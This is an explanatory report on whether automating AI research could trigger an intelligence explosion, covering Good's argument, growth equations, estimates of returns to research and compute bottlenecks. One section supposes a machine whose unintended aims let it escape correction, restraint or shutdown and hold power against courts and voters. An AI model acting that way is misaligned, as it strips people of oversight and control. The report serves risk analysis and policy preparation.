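# Whether an intelligence explosion could give a developer or a machine more power than society can manage

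## What is an intelligence explosion, and why does it raise a question of power?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that would follow if AI systems took over AI research and development (R&D). The British statistician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1959 and named it in 1965. For decades it was discussed mostly in science fiction, internet forums and the writing of a few philosophers and computer scientists, but it has since reached the companies that build AI. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urged governments to start preparing for one. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, along with the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, two leading AI companies. A news report on the paper,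 *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), adds that Chan, Winter and colleagues think such an explosion is far from certain.

Courts, elections, competitors and foreign governments can restrain a company or a ruler because neither is far more powerful than they are. Chan and colleagues fear that a sudden advance in AI could put one party so far ahead that these checks would no longer work.

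### What AI research consists of

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, called frontier models. Building one takes compute (the computing power of many thousands of specialised chips), data (text, code, images, worked examples) and algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns from the data). In a training run, the chips process the data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A run can take three months or more. Further training often follows, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from the attempts that succeed.

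Most of the research happens before the full-scale training run. Researchers have far more ideas than they could try at full size, so they test them in experiments, often small training runs, and use the results to guess what will still work at large scale. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute, and a developer with enough chips can run a great many copies at once. Training, experiments and inference therefore compete for the same chips.

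Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, has risen quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Such gains matter for the speed of any feedback loop because a developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while making more chips requires factories that take years to build. Chan and colleagues mainly discuss a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would run on better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed.

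Automating AI research means having AI systems think up changes, write the code, launch experiments, read the results, and decide which ideas to include in the next expensive run. Automation can be partial, as when a system writes code on request but people still choose the questions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish being able to automate research from actually doing it. They consider research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, but a developer might still employ people because of regulation or slowness to change.

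Full automation would change the size of the workforce as well as its composition. Frontier developers employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as present ones.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good wrote about the idea several times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers working up from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, to one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more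 economical successor. Good guessed that the date would be 1978.

The famous version of the argument comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". The argument leaves implicit that the process has to repeat, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a series in which the first system creates a second, the second a third, and so on, each better at AI research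 than its maker.

Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good said, an intelligence explosion need not follow, because the gains may shrink. If each machine is 10 percent more capable than the one before, the newest is more than a hundred times as capable as the first after 49 generations. But in *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a case in which a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Capability then never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

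Good's argument needs the unstated premise that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Chalmers's version of this premise, the proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The premise could fail because of diminishing returns, as in the example, because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems turn out not to be much better designers. But it only has to hold for enough generations to carry AI well past human ability. Whether it would is an empirical question about growth rates and the supply of chips.

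Chalmers shows that the argument requires only some ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at programming, and a link from that ability to others that people care about. It does not require a single quantity called intelligence, which many researchers doubt exists. The link is a substantive assumption. Chalmers's list of things people might care about includes doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world, and these abilities may not all improve with programming skill. How much power an intelligence explosion would give depends heavily on which ones do.

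### Recursive self-improvement, and what counts as an explosion

Recursive self-improvement is the common name for the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, with popularising the term, and plausibly with coining it, in works from 2001 and 2008. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length treatment of how to make a powerful AI benevolent, used the near-synonym "recursive self-enhancement" in its opening chapters to describe a "seed" AI rewriting itself until it is far beyond human level. Yudkowsky then titled an online essay of 1 December 2008 "Recursive Self-Improvement". According to a summary that the forum user MinibearRex later reposted in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued there that a process good at improving other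 processes should either stall or shoot upward when turned on itself, and is very unlikely to settle at anything like a human pace.

People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, applied it to software that improves itself. Ord uses it more broadly, including for cases where humans still do nearly all the work or where the gains soon peter out. Cunningham and colleagues cite a definition from two Anthropic authors that limits it to technology whose improvement is fully automatic. A claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" may therefore be close to a truism under Ord's usage but startling under the Anthropic definition.

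The term "intelligence explosion" has the same problem, and two papers from September 2026 define it very differently. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is an ordinary property of some equations. In an old illustration that Chalmers retells, computing speed doubles after two years of research. Machines do the research, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The intervals add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Physical limits would intervene well before that, so the model must have stopped describing the world by then. Ord, who works with such equations, is not sure that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen.

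The definition from Chan and colleagues suits a question about power better, because a finite burst of progress could be enough to overwhelm a regulator or a rival. "Intelligence explosion" has that meaning from here on. The definition is loose, and they concede that making it precise is tricky and remains to be done. But it fits Good's usage fairly well, since in 1962 he explained "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for the weaker condition that AI progress keeps speeding up without more people, chips or other outside inputs. A software-driven explosion requires this acceleration, though the acceleration need not last indefinitely.

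### Power, and who might hold it

Power here means the ability to get one's way even when a court rules otherwise, voters want someone else, customers can turn to other suppliers, or rival firms or states resist. Intelligence alone does not give a system this power, because it might outthink everybody and still have no means of acting on its conclusions. Many governments have also been powerful without being especially intelligent.

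Either a developer or a machine might come to hold such power. A developer here means the person, company or state that directs the most capable AI. A machine means an AI system with aims its developers and users did not intend, which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down. The system would hold such power if events went according to its aims even when people with legal authority tried to stop it, whether or not it had feelings or wanted to rule.

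Good considered both the machine's power and its developer's. Good's sentence about the last invention ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. If the condition fails, the machine is the party to worry about. If it holds, somebody controls the machine, but "us" does not specify who. In 1959 Good had hoped to give machines the aim of serving human beings, which also leaves open who would control them. The 1962 essay comes closest to an answer. In it, Good wanted a single machine to be under the control of the United Nations sooner or later, for fear that several would come into conflict. Good supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines might meet at a summit and decide to connect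 themselves into one, though it is hard to tell how serious this was.

Speed matters in both cases because it changes how much progress a lead represents. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. At a steady pace, the follower is three months of progress behind. If the leader's work speeds up tenfold before the follower's does, the leader can make as much progress in those three months as would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. Ord expects this kind of widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or states could grow into large differences in power.

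In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage", as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. A group could seize one country, or a company could put itself beyond the reach of its regulators, with much less. Having such an advantage also doesn't necessarily mean using it. Yudkowsky, who expected the first self-improving AI to have "nearly absolute physical power", insisted that a benevolent system might possess that power without ruling anyone.

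### The chain of claims

The argument that automated research could give a developer or a machine power that nobody can check depends on several claims, and each could be false even if the ones before it are true.

1. AI systems take over AI research. They might not, if some essential part of the work goes on needing people.
2. Progress accelerates as a result. It might not, if new ideas become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, or if experiments run short of chips.
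3. One party gains a large lead. Rivals might instead speed up at the same time, or copy the leader's methods.
4. That party turns its lead into power. Armies, factories and public offices might change too slowly for better AI to count for much, or the leader might hold back.
5. Existing checks fail. Courts, voters, competitors and other states might still be able to resist, perhaps with capable AI of their own.

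These five claims are less likely to all be true than they seem when read straight through. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about 33 percent. But even without an intelligence explosion, a government could use AI to escape the control of its courts, or an AI system could escape human control during ordinary progress. The danger would therefore be lower, but would remain, if an early claim were false.

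## How could AI that does AI research speed up its own progress?

AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own progress through a feedback loop. Better systems give a developer a larger, faster and more able research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems. Chan and colleagues point out that technology has had such loops before, since better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps design better chips. This loop may differ in how much of the work AI would do. If software does a tenth of a job, doubling its speed shortens the job by only 5 percent, but if AI does all of it, doubling its speed halves the time.

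Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies advanced AI, distinguishes two kinds of software progress. An efficiency improvement lets a new system do what an old one did with less compute, so the same chips can run more copies. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly an efficiency improvement. A capability improvement lets a system do things its predecessors could not do, or do the same things better. The two overlap in practice, because a developer that learns to train a model with half the compute can use the saved compute to train a larger and more capable model.

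### The size of the workforce

Chan and colleagues get their figure of millions of automated researchers by dividing the number of tokens a developer's chips can generate in a day by the number one researcher would need. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which they use as the estimate for one researcher's working day. Ten trillion divided by 500,000 is 20 million researchers.

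Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. The low end is still hundreds of times the staff of any frontier developer. But if expert-level systems need much more compute to run than present ones, the workforce would shrink in proportion. The estimate also counts all of OpenAI's inference compute, so any chips still used to serve customers would have to be subtracted.

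A workforce 5,000 times as large does not do research 5,000 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for the results of others. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how these losses compare with the growth of the workforce, and economists have a standard equation for that comparison.

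### The growth equation

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe how research drives technology in general. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the quality of AI software. The simplest measure is efficiency, meaning how much work a fixed stock of chips can do.
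- t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which software quality rises.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or automated, adjusted for how productive they are.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice the labour brings twice the progress. Below 1, the researchers get in one another's way.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a given amount of labour produces half the percentage growth once A has doubled.

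Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is A^(−β) × E^λ. The first factor falls as the easy ideas run out, and the second rises as the workforce grows. E depends on hiring while people do the research, but once AI does all of it, E depends on A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. E then equals kA for some constant k, and substituting kA for E gives a growth rate of k^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises.

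The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so the condition for acceleration is r > 1. To keep software improving at a steady percentage rate while A doubles, a developer has to multiply its research labour by 2^(1/r). Under full automation, doubling A also doubles the research labour. At r = 1.39, for example, steady progress needs 65 percent more labour per doubling, but full automation supplies 100 percent more, so the next doubling is faster.

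When r is below 1, the loop supplies less labour than steady progress needs. AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before, and after ten doublings progress is a quarter as fast as it was at the start. When r is exactly 1, the loop supplies just enough labour, and every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits.

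The same equation suggests a way to estimate r from past data. If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional test. Limits on how far research can be split among many workers could still delay the acceleration. The available estimates centre above 1, with wide margins of error.

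A burst of progress could still happen if r were below 1. Forethought treats the initial jump in speed, when research is automated, separately from any acceleration afterwards. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of automated ones could immediately make progress much faster, even if it then slowed down year by year. A developer might gain a large lead during such a burst.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

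Chan and colleagues work an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

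The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, the fifth 1.5 and the ninth about half a month. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. Those nine doublings take about 17 months in total. By then, a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

This timetable depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio, r. In Jones's theory λ is at most 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the staff makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating one another's work. The tenfold point would move from 17 months to nearly two years if λ were 1 and r stayed the same, or if efficiency initially doubled every six months, as Forethought estimated in 2025. If λ exceeded β by only 0.1, the tenfold point would be five years away and require 33 doublings, a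 gain of more than a billionfold. Software might reach its limits before then.

The example could also be too slow, since it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in speed that automation would bring. But the equation gives an implausible size for that jump. Going from 4,000 people to 20 million researchers with λ at 1.40 would make progress about 150,000 times as fast overnight, which no laboratory with a fixed stock of chips for experiments could achieve. Chan and colleagues make no such prediction, and they caution that economists have checked these models only against growth of a few percent a year. The 17-month figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly a modest surplus compounds.

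### More researchers or better ones

It makes sense to assume that E rises in proportion to A if A is the efficiency of running AI, because gains in efficiency then provide more researchers. But existing estimates of r use the efficiency of training AI, and gains in training efficiency produce more capable researchers rather than more researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A in both cases, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

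*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) disputes the assumption that enough researchers can always make up for a lack of talent. The benchmark model implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper rejects this as implausible and treats capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the output per unit of compute on the tasks AI already does, and increasing it acts like adding more automated researchers.

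The objection weakens the case for an explosion driven by running ever more copies of a mediocre system, but it may strengthen the case for one driven by better systems. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace an outstanding one, a gain in capability is worth more than the equation implies, and Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons why the true r could be higher than the estimates. Ord similarly regards the efficiency-only model as something of a lower bound, because AI can also work on its own intelligence. He notes that the model describes a "labour explosion" and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence.

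### Three loops with different delays

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, add two feedback loops that work through hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials. More or better chips then allow larger training runs and more automated researchers.

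The table gives their rough estimates for each loop. The odds are the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, ignoring human obstacles such as regulation or war. The last column gives the possible gain in effective compute (compute adjusted for software efficiency) before the loop nears physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates alone | Possible gain |
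|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model; much less to improve an existing one | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print the chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 |

A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but replacing the world's existing AI chips takes much longer. NVIDIA's sales had been doubling about every 12 months, and Davidson and colleagues infer from this that factories would need roughly a year to make as many AI chips as already exist.

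The feedback loop in which AI improves AI software has the shortest delay, but it is the least certain to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and developers can collect data on their own work. But ideas for better software may run out faster than the research workforce grows. Chip production faces less of this problem, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, as long as there are enough raw materials. If robots also improve robot technology, doubling their number more than doubles output.

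Progress could therefore accelerate even if software research alone fails to sustain the acceleration. Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios plausible. In the first, nothing accelerates until AI has automated the whole supply chain. Progress then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the second, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then stalls, while hardware continues to improve slowly. In the third, software improves explosively by a factor of a million or more, which shortens the delays in making hardware, so the later loops start fast too.

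These paths would give power to different people. A software explosion would favour whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms when it began, most likely one or more American companies. An explosion that needed new chips would also depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed new factories, mines and power stations would involve many more countries, including China and the Gulf states. On the slower paths, more companies and countries could withhold something the explosion needed, and they would have more time to do so.

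Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one jump in capability as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The nine doublings in the 17-month example multiply efficiency by 512, which would deliver slightly less than one such jump. Taking 17 months to get there is not alarming in itself, but at the speed the developer would then have reached, the equation gives the next nine doublings in about six weeks.

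### Weak loops that accelerate together

Davidson and colleagues put the odds of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90 percent for all three loops. Each combination has better odds than any of its loops alone, because the loops feed one another. Suppose that doubling the research workforce produces only 0.6 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.6 of a doubling in the chips' computing power. Either loop alone would fade. But the number of automated researchers is proportional to computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so the two gains together produce 1.2 doublings of the workforce, and progress accelerates.

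In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of industries in which research in one can make research in another more productive. This technological feedback loop is joined by an economic one, because higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

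They also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 percent automated, growth in the model reaches infinity within six years. The six-year figure reflects the model's equations more than it predicts real timing, but the 5 percent figure is informative. An economy in which people still did nearly all the work outside software could supply the extra push that a weak software loop lacked. In the model, the result holds even if some tasks resist automation, provided that the automation of other tasks advances fast enough.

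A similar effect could link rival developers. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's version compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder that research has become. If the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold.

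Improvements also spread between laboratories through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose that, at two identical laboratories, each unit of improvement leads to another 0.8 units at the same laboratory and 0.3 at its rival. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone. But if both improve by one unit, each then gains 1.1 units, 0.8 from its own work and 0.3 from the other's, and the pair accelerates. An explosion of this kind would tend to advance several developers at once, and a regulator who examined each company separately could miss it.

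In Burtsev's model, extra money or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress is poor evidence that the loop has become self-amplifying. Slow progress doesn't rule out self-amplification either, because a loop that has just passed the threshold may amplify improvements too slowly for anyone to notice.

### Generation time and Ord's theorem

When r is above 1 in Chan and colleagues' equation, each doubling takes less time than the last. If each takes 76 percent as long as the one before, starting from 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. The curve of A against time becomes vertical at that date, which mathematicians call a singularity, less than two months after progress passes ten times its present speed. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints rule out a singularity, but the shape of the curve just before it still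 matters for how sudden an explosion could be.

Ord argues that the equation makes such growth look easier than it is. It treats feedback as continuous, so that every tiny gain in A immediately speeds up research. A real improvement has to go through a cycle in which a person or an AI has the idea, tests it, builds it into a new system and puts that system to work. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades.

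Ord starts from the equation dA/dt = kA^p. The exponent p equals 1 + λ − β, and although Ord's own label for it is r, it is a different quantity from the ratio λ/β. (In the 17-month example both come to about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1.) With continuous feedback, any p above 1 produces a vertical curve. Ord then replaces continuous feedback with separate cycles. Let T_n be the length of the nth cycle. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

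- The cycles get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. In symbols, the sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite.
- The gains from the cycles add up to more than any finite limit.

If only finitely many cycles finish before some date, and each adds a finite amount, the total at that date is finite. If infinitely many cycles finish but their gains add up to a finite total, A stays below that total. If infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period and their gains add up to more than any finite total, A passes every finite level before the period ends.

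Ord credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with a 1985 illustration in which capability doubles after two years, then one year, then six months and so on. It meets both conditions, and capability reaches infinity after four years. If no cycle can take less than three months, the doublings instead take two years, one year, six months, and then three months each. Capability then never becomes infinite, but it goes from taking two years to double to growing sixteenfold every year.

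Growth can also be faster than exponential even if generation time has a minimum. If successive three-month cycles multiply capability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, capability rises about a thousandfold in the first year and about 67 million-fold in the second, but it is finite at every date. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at three months, which is why Ord insists on measuring generation time. No gain per cycle, however large, can produce a singularity unless the cycle lengths add up to a finite total. Cycle lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

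Burtsev's model implies a similar limit for a different reason. In each development cycle, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number, however much research the developer does. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect could grow by at most 50 percent every six months.

In the 17-month example, each doubling from the third onwards takes less than the roughly three months currently needed to train a leading model. This schedule could still hold if one training run delivered several doublings at once, or if most gains came from improving finished models. Developers could also shorten the runs. Forethought suggests that better algorithms might keep reducing training time, but Ord expects it to reach a minimum.

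Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through four phases. Capability would first grow exponentially at the pace set by human researchers. As AI took over the research, the generation time would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the generation time could not fall any further, growth would become exponential again, but much steeper than before. Finally, capability would level off as the possible improvements ran out. Nobody knows how steep growth would be in the third phase or at what level capability would plateau.

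It would also be hard for an observer to tell which path AI was on. A measure of AI capability that grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would never reach a singularity if the pattern continued, though it might seem headed for one. The apparent path also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Even unlimited efficiency might leave an AI system weak at work whose results nobody can score cleanly, which may include much of politics and persuasion.

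For the question of power, the infinite case matters less than how fast progress is in the finite ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, and warns that this alone would bring a decade of progress every year.

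## What could slow or stop the loop?

A tenfold speed-up would last only if automated researchers could keep finding improvements after the easy ones were gone, with hardly any additional chips. Past data suggest that the improvements might continue, but economists disagree about whether they could do so without many more chips. Almost nobody has measured the other possible limits, such as data, training time and the number of researchers who can usefully work at once.

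### Ideas that get harder to find

In many fields, including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required substantially more research labour as the easy discoveries ran out. Chan and colleagues take this finding from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues.

Automated AI research would face the same problem, but its workforce would grow much faster. According to Chan and colleagues, efficiency gains at the present pace would multiply a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Diminishing returns would have to be steep to stop such a loop. The returns to research effort, r, measure how steep they are.

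The estimates of r behind the 17-month example come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of software quality with the growth of research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured quality by training efficiency, and effort by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield. Suppose the number of authors doubled every 18 months and efficiency doubled every year. In three years, efficiency would double three times and the number of authors twice, so r would be 1.5.

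The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are wide. Those for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below 1, so the loop could easily fade in both subfields. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models use techniques from computer vision, for example, but a count of language researchers leaves out the people who invented those techniques. Chan and colleagues point out that such omissions distort r only if the missing workforce grew at a different rate from the counted one, and nobody knows whether it did.

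A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly over the same years. Some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Citing Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), they say it brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Some of the apparent progress in software was therefore possible only because researchers had more chips. If the stock of chips were fixed, they could no longer look for algorithms that suit ever larger runs, and r would be lower than the historical data suggest.

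Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes a rough correction for this. One estimate has efficiency at image recognition doubling every 9 months. OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months. Using the slower figure multiplies r by 9/16. The same correction would lower Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to between about 0.7 and 1.1, though it is based on image recognition and may not suit language models.

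The estimates may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as further training and better tools for the finished model. These improvements have been an important source of recent progress. The historical evidence makes acceleration plausible but doesn't firmly establish that r is above 1.

### Research without more chips

Labour is the only input to research in those estimates. Ho and Whitfill also calculate what happens if research needs a fixed supply of compute. They use compute's share of research spending to guess that 1 percent more compute raises research effort by about two-thirds of 1 percent, and that 1 percent more labour raises it by about one-third of 1 percent. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26 percent. The value of r, which determines whether the loop accelerates, falls to a third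 of the original figure. This puts the central estimates between 0.4 and 0.63, at which the loop would fade.

Ho and Whitfill's calculation assumes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ (sigma), is exactly 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for missing compute. Researchers might, for example, choose experiments more carefully and design smaller ones. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra researchers mostly wait for chips because every good idea eventually needs a large test.

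Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress on fixed chips becomes explosive. In the notation of Chan and colleagues' growth equation, with γ (gamma) for the weight of compute in research, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the familiar condition that r exceeds 1.
- If σ equals 1, (1 − γ)λ must exceed β.
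- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any automation. Whether automation could set one off therefore depends largely on whether σ is above or below 1.

The estimate of how easily compute can replace staff uses data on four developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one firm in one year and includes staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used in training. If firms shifted heavily towards compute as it became cheaper relative to staff, the two are probably substitutes.

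The baseline version uses the raw amount of research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. The other version uses the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

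The two versions give opposite answers because one uses the price of a fixed amount of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. The price of computation fell steeply compared with wages, and firms spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Firms still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with labour.

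Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline has better data, but it relies on raw compute. If that were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it reversed it.

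A σ near zero is also hard to reconcile with the past decade. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant and nothing could replace them, effective research effort did not grow. Yet software efficiency kept rising, which would mean that ideas were not getting harder to find. It seems more likely that researchers learned a good deal from smaller experiments.

Even if compute and labour are complements, the possible gain from adding researchers depends on how strongly they complement each other. If they start with equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's equation, an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, but could raise it sixteenfold at 0.8. Complementarity would prevent self-sustaining acceleration in either case, but a sixteenfold increase would still be large enough to put a developer years ahead.

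Researchers seem to think they could manage with much less compute. Forethought reports that those interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, expected to work about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Under Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds figure, the same cut would slow progress by nearly 80 percent. But the researchers were estimating the effect of a cut they had not experienced.

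The dispute depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative, a developer can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible because people already make useful predictions from very small runs, but they call the evidence on compute mixed and ask for more data.

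### Data and stubborn tasks

AI has learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples that experts wrote. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

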